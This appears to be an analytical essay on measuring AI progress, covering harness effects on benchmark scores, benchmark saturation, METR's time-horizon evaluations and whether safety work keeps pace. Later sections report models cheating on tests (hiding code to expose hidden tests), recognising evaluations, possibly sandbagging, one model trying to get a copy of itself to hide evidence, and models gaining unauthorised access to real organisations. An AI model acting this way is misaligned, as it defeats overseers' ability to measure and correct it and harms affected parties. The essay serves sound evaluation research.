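| BenchCAD: writing code for a 3D part (overlap, 0 to 1) | 0.366 to 0.821 | 0.376 to 0.675 | 0.437 to 0.843 |
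| GDP.pdf: questions on professional documents | 83.4% to 85.5% | 82.7% to 87.1% | 85.4% to 85.1% |

Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the gain from tools shrank slightly on charts, grew on 3D parts and vanished on documents. The gain depends on the task, and these comparisons don't support a general claim that each generation gets more out of its tools.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The clearest case of a harness effect dates from the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. A player scores higher by solving a game in fewer actions, and people can solve every game.

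In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the context window. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
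|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline scores differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. With effort held fixed, the adapter added between 35.9 and 80.5 points. Changing the effort level made a large difference in the Standard harness but hardly any in the adapter, so testing at only one level would have led to a badly mistaken estimate of how much the harness matters in general.

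The adapter runs scored higher, and on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, they also used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. A likely reason is that a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to redo much of it.

The 62.7% score shows how Astra compares with other companies' models on the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also thinks a future AI with general human-level ability should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The 99.9% score shows how well Astra can do with the features OpenAI built for it, which is more useful to customers who will have those features. Neither score is the "true" one, and ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score for future models.

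ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which the model can write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the movement of patrols. ARC Prize attributes the PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

### Separating the model from the harness

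Many readers met the 99.9% next to a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Let $S$ be the score, $O$ and $N$ the old and new models, and $a$ and $b$ the old and new harnesses. The apparent gain then splits into two parts:

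$$S(N,b)-S(O,a) = \underbrace{S(N,a)-S(O,a)}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{S(N,b)-S(N,a)}_{\text{harness}}$$

On ARC-AGI-3, the harness accounts for 37.2 points of the apparent 92.1-point gain, or 40%. The remaining 54.9 points are still a very large improvement.

That split measures the harness by how much it helps the new model. One could equally measure it by how much it helps the old model, Sol, but that requires Sol's score in the adapter. If Sol had scored 60% there (a made-up figure), the harness would account for 52.2 points and the model for only 39.9. If the adapter hadn't helped Sol at all, the whole 92.1 points would depend on having the new model. Fully separating the two effects therefore requires four scores, one for each model in each harness.

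R&D World gives all four for BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web.

| | One agent | Several agents | Effect of several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 points |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 points |
| Effect of the newer model | 3.7 points | 4.8 points | |

Comparing Opus 4.8 working alone with a team of Mythos 5 agents would show a gain of 9.0 points. Averaged over the two ways of splitting that gain, 4.75 points come from the team harness and 4.25 from the newer model. In log-odds, the harness raised Opus 4.8's score by 0.36 and Mythos 5's by 0.64, so the newer model gained more from it, unlike with tools on HLE.

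Teams of agents use more tokens than single agents, so part of their advantage may come from the larger budget. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, a team of ten agents scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 points above the best single agent. The team also finished 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of ten million tokens, but at a higher cost. A fair test of teamwork would compare a team and a single agent at equal total cost.

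If the old model is no longer available, the next best option is to run the new model in the old harness. This gives one estimate of the model's contribution, though it may miss abilities the old harness can't use.

### Harness effects in coding

The largest differences in coding come from public leaderboards. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in three harnesses: 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code, 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA and 81.8% in ForgeCode. *The Harness Effect* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Opus scored 42% in a minimal harness and 78% in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research.

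These figures show that a harness can matter a great deal, but they are weak evidence of how much it usually does. Vaughan's second article lists Claude Code with an unspecified version of Opus at 77% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 19 points above the leaderboard figure for Opus 4.6, so something besides the harness must have differed, such as the model version or the settings. Teams that submit to a public leaderboard can also tune their harness to its tasks.

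METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison, in response to critics who suspected that METR's simple harnesses understated models' time horizons. It compares Claude Code and Codex with two of METR's own harnesses. One is a basic ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated one.

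Neither Claude Code nor Codex did clearly better than the scaffold it was compared with. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of random resamples of the data. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of resamples. METR had seen no major improvement in earlier tests with other models either.

METR checked several ways the test might have been unfair to the products. It corrected runs that the scoring code had wrongly rejected. It also raised Opus 4.5's token limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, which hardly changed the preliminary result. One remaining weakness is that METR tested GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI made for Codex. METR thinks GPT-5-Codex might do better but doubts it would double the time horizon.

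The transcripts suggest why well-liked products didn't win. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end and submitted a poor solution instead of starting again. Companies design these products for work in which a person checks in regularly, but nobody does in METR's tests.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) also finds small differences in success between harnesses. With the same model, pass rates were within 8 percentage points of each other, and most of those gaps could be chance. But tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Each harness had its own typical way of failing, such as sitting idle until time ran out, and the same patterns appeared with both models in the study.

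The results are compatible if a harness matters most when it lacks something the task requires. Astra did much worse in a long game when it lost its reasoning between moves, and a minimal harness may have lacked something needed for CORE-Bench. Switching between harnesses that already provide the essentials seems to affect cost more than the success rate. METR's null result is therefore reassuring for the tasks and models it covered, but it doesn't rule out a large effect in work that depends on memory or a special tool.

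### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare in percentage points. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If $S_0(C)$ is the score without the enhancement at training compute $C$, and $S_1(C)$ is the score with it, the gain $\kappa$ satisfies

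$$S_0(\kappa C) = S_1(C)$$

Suppose a developer trains several models that differ only in compute and finds that each tenfold increase adds $b$ to the log-odds of success. An enhancement that adds $g$ then has a compute-equivalent gain of

$$\kappa = 10^{g/b}$$

Tools added 0.33 to the log-odds of Opus 4.8 on HLE. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds $b$ to the log-odds, this gain would equal a 4.5-fold increase in compute with $b$ at 0.5, a 2.1-fold increase with $b$ at 1.0, and a 20-fold increase with $b$ at 0.25. The estimate depends as much on $b$ as on the gain, and developers don't publish $b$.

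Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompting methods, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating better training data. Most improved benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Enhancements that required further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. Increasing training compute fivefold instead would add four times the cost of the original run, so the enhancement would be at least 400 times cheaper.

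The saving applies only to training. An enhancement that makes a model try each task ten times raises the cost of every use, which extra training may not do. Extra training could therefore end up cheaper for a heavily used service.

The method is also unreliable when a gain is far outside the range of the available models. On Chartography, tools added 2.13 to Fable 5.1's log-odds, and with the same assumed slope of 0.5, the compute-equivalent gain would be about 18,000. Nobody has trained models over such a range, so the figure shows little more than that the gain is very large. For some tasks, such as reporting today's exchange rate, the gain has no finite value because no amount of training compute can replace access to current information.

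The 2023 estimates predate reasoning models, so they shouldn't be applied to current ones. A more practical method for outsiders is to compare the gain from tools with the gain from one model to the next, which requires no secret data. Without tools, HLE log-odds rose by 0.26 from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The tools raised Opus 4.8's log-odds by 0.33, about 1.25 times as much, so Opus 4.8 with tools (57.9%) scored higher than Opus 5 without them (56.3%). This result holds only for HLE and this pair of models.

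### Capability growth after release

After a developer finishes training a model, people keep improving the harnesses, adding tools and raising budgets for as long as the model is in use. ForgeCode scored 81.8% with Opus 4.6, which shows that outsiders can build a harness that gets much more from a released model than the developer's own does, at least on a public benchmark. Davidson and colleagues warn that controlling the most capable enhancements may be difficult because so many people and organisations could enhance a frontier model.

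A sound measurement at release is therefore a lower bound on what the same weights can later do. Cheating, leaked answers or a lucky run can inflate the score and make the bound invalid. Even when the bound is valid, some users may get less than the published score because their harness is poor or their requests trigger stricter safeguards.

How far a model might exceed its measured performance depends on elicitation, the effort testers made to bring out its best performance. If they have already tried several harnesses, large budgets and many attempts, later gains are likely to be smaller. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR asked OpenAI about elicitation and checked whether risk would stay low if time horizons grew aggressively for another six months. At a doubling time of four months, six months of growth would multiply the horizon by 2.8. METR meant this margin to cover further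 development in general, which would include new models as well as better use of the old one. It said it couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend.

A similar margin works for an ordinary benchmark. Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model completes 35% at release, which is -0.62 in log-odds. An improvement of 0.70, as large as the one DeepSeek reported from tools on HLE, would raise the score to 0.08, or 52%. The model would then need the stronger safeguards even though nobody had retrained it. To allow for a later gain of that size, the company would have to strengthen safeguards once the release score reached 33%.

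Improvements in harnesses can distort a trend line. If researchers test each model only at release, a 2026 model gets a newer harness than a 2024 model did, and the harness's contribution looks like progress in the models. Retesting a few old models in the current harness shows how much of the rise comes from the harness. Some old models will gain little because nobody trained them to use its features, and the ability to use those features is part of what newer models have learned.

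## Judging whether evaluation keeps up

The reliability of a model's score at release depends on the quality of the test and how much time the testers had. Four lengths of time help show whether evaluation keeps up with the models: how long a test takes to build, how long it remains useful for distinguishing the best models, how long evaluators have with a model before release, and how long a sound evaluation takes.

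Evaluators keep up with a single release if their access to the model lasts at least as long as the evaluation. To keep up over several years, they must also finish building each new test before the old one becomes too easy for new models. METR's time-horizon suite has the best public record of all four lengths of time: how long access lasts, how long an evaluation takes, how long a new test takes to build, and how long a test stays hard enough to be useful.

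| Time | METR's record |
|---|---|
| From one edition of the suite to the next | About ten months, twice (March 2025, January 2026, November 2026) |
| Useful life of the January 2026 edition | 99 days, until METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable |
| Access before release | Ten working days for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| One evaluation | At least one to two weeks |

The access was barely long enough, and replacing the suite took about three times as long as the suite lasted. For 196 days, from 8 May to 20 November 2026, METR had no public suite that could reliably measure the best models. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have grown 3.4-fold in that time.

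METR (2026) took all 73 new tasks in the January edition from an existing collection, after they had passed its quality checks. Designing longer tasks from scratch probably takes more work.

Running the tests is the quick part of an evaluation. METR says that its roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to review suspicious runs. New releases can also create a backlog. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* put METR's size at about 30 people in April 2026. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released six new models, counting Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as one. Testing them one after another would take METR 6 to 12 weeks.

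METR therefore skips some models and publishes results for others late. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and METR published its time horizon on 3 February 2026. In August 2026, METR's tracker still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and a model's absence from the chart doesn't indicate how capable it is.

### The useful life of a task suite

If the frontier's time horizon is $h$ and doubles every $T$ months, the time until it reaches the longest task length the suite can reliably measure, $t_{\max}$, is

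$$\text{useful life} = T\times\log_2\frac{t_{\max}}{h}$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. The reliable limit $t_{\max}$ is shorter than the longest task, because evaluators also need tasks that the model fails. The hardest tasks in METR's January suite took people about 30 hours, according to Lee, but METR trusted its results only up to 16 hours.

In February 2026, the frontier was at about 12 hours. With a doubling time of four months, it would reach the suite's 16-hour limit in $4\times\log_2(16/12) = 1.7$ months. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February, so the frontier should have reached that limit around 11 April. The next model METR placed at 16 hours or more was Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May, and METR issued the warning with that estimate.

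The agreement is partly luck, because Opus 4.6's horizon was so uncertain. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. At 8 hours, the suite would have had four months left, and at 20 it would already have expired. METR (2026) also found that results become more sensitive to the choice of statistical model as the suite saturates. The formula is therefore most useful for planning early in a suite's life.

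Even then, a jump in capability can shorten a suite's useful life. When METR launched the suite in January, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, which gives an expected life of 6.3 months, but the suite lasted only about half that long.

Turning the formula around gives the task length that a suite needs for a chosen life $L$:

$$t_{\max} = h\times 2^{L/T}$$

Suppose evaluators want a suite to last two years, and the frontier starts at 40 hours, roughly the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra.

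| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Task length needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11 times | 430 hours, or 11 working weeks |
| 4 months | 64 times | 2,560 hours, or 15 working months |
| 3.6 months | 102 times | 4,060 hours, or two working years |
| 89 days | 295 times | 11,800 hours, or six working years |

Lee calculates that having a programmer attempt a 160-hour task once costs at least $8,000, since METR pays at least $50 an hour. At that rate, one attempt at a 4,000-hour task would cost $200,000, and METR prefers to average several successful attempts. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers even for tasks of several weeks, because many would have to leave their jobs.

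The calendar is a worse obstacle than the money. Someone who starts a 4,000-hour task today will finish in two years, just as models reach tasks of that length. A team can't finish much sooner, because METR chooses tasks that can't easily be split up. If a person works 167 hours a month, the life left once the human time is known is

$$T\log_2\frac{t}{h} - \frac{t}{167}$$

With $T = 3.6$ months and $h = 40$ hours, a 500-hour task has about 10 months of useful life left after people have been timed on it, and a 2,000-hour task has about 8. The best length is around 870 hours, which leaves just under 11 months. These figures ignore the time needed to design the task, so the real ones would be lower. With a doubling time of seven months, the best task with a measured human time would have lasted more than two years. At the recent pace, a suite that lasts two years has to use estimated human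 times or a measure other than human time.

### How quickly benchmarks saturate

Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, remained useful for about four years. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, according to Lee. More recent tests have usually remained useful for less time, despite being much harder.

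| Benchmark | Launch | Early best score | State by September 2026 | Time | Changes to the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | OpenAI had rejected it in February as a measure of coding ability | 18 months | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 13.4% | 60.9% without tools | Not saturated after 20 months | Cut to 2,500 questions in 2025 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% | 14 months | Corrected in June 2026, from 50 problems to 43 |
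| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | Under 6 months in the better harness | None |

Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. The change of task set makes little difference to that conclusion, because even if all seven missing problems counted as failures, the score would be 42 out of 50, or 84%.

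The starting score for Humanity's Last Exam depends on the model. Lee's 13.4% is for o3-mini. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl put the leading score at about 5% at the beginning of 2025 and 25% in October of that year.

A very low starting score evidently doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will last long, because its lifespan also depends on how steeply scores rise with capability. A steeper slope allows sharper comparisons between models but shortens the benchmark's life. Going from 5% to 95% takes a gain of $2\ln 19 = 5.9$ in log-odds. If the frontier rises by 15 ECI points a year, a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 covers that range in $5.9/(0.21\times15) = 1.9$ years, while one with WeirdML's slope of 0.08 takes 4.9 years.

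Long-lived benchmarks are especially valuable for measuring how fast capabilities improve. Epoch AI says the main limit on its study of acceleration was the shortage of benchmarks that cover enough model releases.

### Faulty tasks

Errors in a benchmark limit the score a model can reach by answering correctly. Lee reports that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Those errors cause about a tenth of the failures for a model that scores 40%, but could cause two thirds for one that scores 90%. Scores near the limit may therefore reflect errors in the answer key more than differences between models.

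OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark because of how the problems were chosen, but these 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of it. If no honest solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a higher score would be a sign that the model had memorised answers. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

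Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath corrected errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, concluded in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong. METR's suite also had many faults, and METR removed or redefined about a third of the original tasks in its January revision.

Experts wrote or checked all these tests, so the high error rates probably reflect how hard it is to write a difficult task with an unambiguous answer. Correcting the errors also makes development take longer than it appears to. Epoch AI published the corrected FrontierMath problems only about three months before the top tier saturated.

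### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can ruin a measurement even when the tasks are sound. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, giving three estimates of the model's 50% time horizon.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
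| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness.

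Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate depends heavily on the rule: 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the five are discarded, which leaves only half the data. Discarding such attempts left METR with no results on several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval around 71 hours.

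The lowest and highest estimates are more than 4.5 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at the recent pace. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. For someone who wants to delegate work and have it done honestly, the 11.3-hour estimate is the most relevant. But it can understate what Sol can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have managed the task without one.

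METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That is reasonable for a decision about one release, but the judgment assumes that the trend still held, so it can't be used as evidence that it did.

METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat. Evaluators can close each loophole, explicitly forbid the shortcut and run the task again, but that adds time to an evaluation with a fixed deadline. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* credits OpenAI with disclosing its own models' cheating. Many of OpenAI's observations came from "deployment simulation", a method that starts from samples of real use.

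### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or perform worse to seem less capable. Either would make the test result a poor guide to what the model does after release.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given a random pair with one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings would identify the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. Both models are now old, and the figures aren't directly comparable, because the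 83% measures how well a model recognizes tests when asked, while the 13% counts only suspicions the model stated.

METR gives no rate for GPT-5.6 Sol but reports substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment, so evaluators can't assume the problem has faded.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $b$ of ordinary situations, recognises a share $q$ of tests, and always behaves well when it does. The tests will show a rate of

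$$b\,(1-q)$$

If $b$ stays at 2% while $q$ rises from 50% to 90%, measured misbehaviour falls from 1% to 0.2%. The model looks five times as safe, although its behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed. An improving safety score is therefore hard to interpret unless evaluators also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested.

METR makes a similar point about Sol, whose overt misbehaviour it found somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's staff had noticed the cheating and concealment and told METR about them, which suggests they would also notice something worse. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

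For now, reading a model's written reasoning helps evaluators check whether it is underperforming on purpose. During the GPT-5 evaluation in 2025, METR used AI to review that reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be doing so. The method works only while the reasoning accurately reflects the model's intentions. OpenAI avoids penalizing models in training for what they write in their reasoning, so that they aren't under pressure to hide those intentions.

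Models also mistake real settings for tests. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, models attacked real organisations while treating them as part of a simulation. More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise, but models that have learned to treat realistic settings as tests may be more likely to make this mistake.

### Time and access before release

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release and found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the testing. It also reported that some testers of o3 had less than a week. METR's procedure takes at least one to two weeks, so it could not have been completed in that time. The ten working days that METR had with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 were just enough, but left no time to deal with a serious fault in the tasks.

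These cases don't form a clean trend, because the companies and testers differ and many models since GPT-4 have been smaller steps that may need less scrutiny. But a two-week test will miss a capability that takes two months to find, even if the model is only a small step beyond the previous one.

Evaluators now have deeper access in some respects. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" that METR used to judge whether its results might be misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the unedited reasoning and instructions for setting up its own harness. Evaluators may learn more from a week with these materials than from a month with the public product.

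The legal terms have changed less. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025 and Sol in 2026, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text. METR says that, under an informal agreement, the staff checked only for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result of their review. Yet OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR warns against treating the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

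The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Annual editions of the assessment were also too slow to keep up, so Bengio and colleagues issued an extra update in October 2025. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold between annual editions.

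### Ways to catch up

Harder tasks are the most direct remedy. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which tested the model's ability to answer without writing out its reasoning, did not have enough of them. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, whereas GPT-5.5 had saturated four. To get even a rough estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The upper end of the estimate therefore depends on that assumption.

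New tasks also lose value if developers train on the same kind of work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered, many of them in areas where OpenAI was openly trying to improve. One or two extra successes could raise the horizon considerably. Keeping tasks secret prevents memorisation but not practice on similar tasks, so a new suite should cover kinds of work that developers haven't concentrated on.

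Estimating how long tasks take people avoids having to wait for them to finish. Random errors in the estimates matter little. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the average over 31 long tasks is off by about $1/\sqrt{31} = 0.18$ doublings, or 20 days of progress. A shared bias doesn't average out, but timing people on a few randomly chosen tasks would reveal a large one at a fraction of the cost of timing them on every task.

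METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two leading participants about the human effort involved and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate it. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human effort, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

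Six models could then spend up to $10,000 a run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. No model can reach 100% on such a test, so it should stay useful for longer than a list of tasks. But it covers a single problem on which people had already made 82 improvements, and further gains may become harder for both people and AI. METR calls the human cost very uncertain, and the agreement between the interviews and Opus only partly reduces that uncertainty.

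Placing evaluators inside companies removes the deadline before release and lets them see models that the public can't. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, according to Mother Jones. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also announced some form of embedded evaluators. Six people is a fifth of the staff METR had in April, and the same arrangement at three companies would take more than half.

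Four METR researchers had already spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to investigate its research pace. At the recent rate, time horizons would have grown about 1.6-fold in that period, and Anthropic trained new models during the investigation. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, worries that as each round of development gets faster, there is less time to check a model before it helps build the next. Evaluators who are there permanently deal with this better than those who visit occasionally.

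Access also creates closer ties between evaluators and AI companies. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of the METR study received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR's updated policy would now require such a person to withdraw. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time, but METR acknowledges that some staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The main weakness is that companies grant access voluntarily and can withhold evidence, as Anthropic's redactions showed. A legal right of access and publication would do more for independence than stricter rules for METR's staff.

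Monitoring after release finds rare behaviour that a test of ordinary size would miss. In the test runs that Anthropic reviewed, models gained unauthorised access to a real organisation about once in 23,500 runs. At that rate, an evaluation of 1,000 runs would have a 4% chance of including at least one such case, while a million runs in ordinary use would produce about 43. Anthropic's cases occurred in a few misconfigured tests, so the rate won't carry over to other settings, but ordinary use will still involve far more runs than an evaluation. However, monitoring comes too late to prevent the first harm, and someone has to act on the alarms, which OpenAI failed to do before the attack on Hugging Face.

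The remaining option is to have AI build the tests, so that evaluation speeds up along with the models. In METR's November trial, which Newsroom America reported, models weren't yet good enough to do this, but they already help to find suspicious runs. Using them as the only check would be risky, because in some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

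People will therefore have to check what the models produce, which limits the saving. If one proposed test in twenty were usable and an expert needed two hours to judge each proposal, finding a usable test would take an average of 40 hours of expert time. Doubling the share of usable proposals would halve that time, but having a model write proposals ten times as fast wouldn't reduce it.

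## Judging whether safety research and safeguards keep up

Evaluation can only find problems. To fix them, developers have to change how they train a model or add safeguards, such as filters for dangerous requests, monitoring of agents, and protection against theft of the model's weights. Many people who work on AI safety think these fixes are falling further behind the models. Their argument has four steps:

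1. Capabilities double within months.
2. Much safety work can begin only once a model exists.
3. AI speeds up safety work less than capability work, because it is harder to check whether safety work has succeeded.
4. The gap between what models can do and what safeguards can handle therefore widens.

Suppose the two kinds of work used to be in balance. Capability progress then becomes $a$ times as fast and safety work $s$ times as fast. After $t$ months, the backlog of safety work, in months of work at the old speed, is

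$$(a-s)\,t$$

METR's estimate for Anthropic gives $a = 1.9$. If safety work sped up by only 1.3 times (a made-up figure), the backlog would grow by 7.2 months a year. If safety work also sped up by 1.9 times, the backlog would stop growing, but a company that was already behind would stay behind. The formula assumes that each gain in capability requires the same amount of safety work. If more capable models need stricter safeguards, the backlog would still grow when both speed up equally.

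There is good evidence that models' time horizons double within months on well-specified software work, where METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months. But doubling the time horizon doesn't necessarily double the safety work. If a company needs new safeguards after each tenfold rise in the time horizon, it has 12 months to build them at this rate, compared with 23 months at the older doubling time of seven months.

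### Starting before the model exists

Amodei (2026) gives the best reason to think safety research has to wait for models capable enough to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that slowing AI development made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can now make good use of extra time because today's models are a very rich source of insight.

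This supports the claim that some research needs sufficiently capable models, but not that each new model forces researchers to start again. Some safety work can be done before a new model exists. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen the protection of its weights and improve alignment. Anthropic is also reviewing its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data.

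Evidence about behaviour can also carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case against severe hidden misalignment in the company's current models partly on experience with earlier models and with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour. But the report acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Experience with earlier models is therefore most useful when a company releases often and each model is a small step, and least useful after a large new pretraining run.

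How much has to carry over depends on how often new models arrive. If preparing safeguards from scratch takes $w$ weeks and a new model arrives every $g$ weeks, a team keeps up when the share of work that carries over is at least

$$1-\frac{g}{w}$$

If safeguards for a model take 20 weeks of work and a new model arrives every eight weeks, 60% of that work must carry over from the previous model. If models arrive every four weeks, the share rises to 80%. A company can measure how much does carry over by running its existing safeguards on a new model before adjusting them and counting how many still work.

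### Safety work done by AI

If AI can do safety research, that research may speed up as models improve. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that Anthropic's automated alignment researchers had mitigated all ten failures they targeted.

Ten out of ten is a strong result, but the sample is small. A system that succeeded on only 74% of such failures would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). More importantly, each target is a failure that someone has already identified. The result is good evidence that AI can help fix known problems, but it is little evidence about whether AI can find unknown ones or tell whether a fix removes the cause or only hides the symptom.

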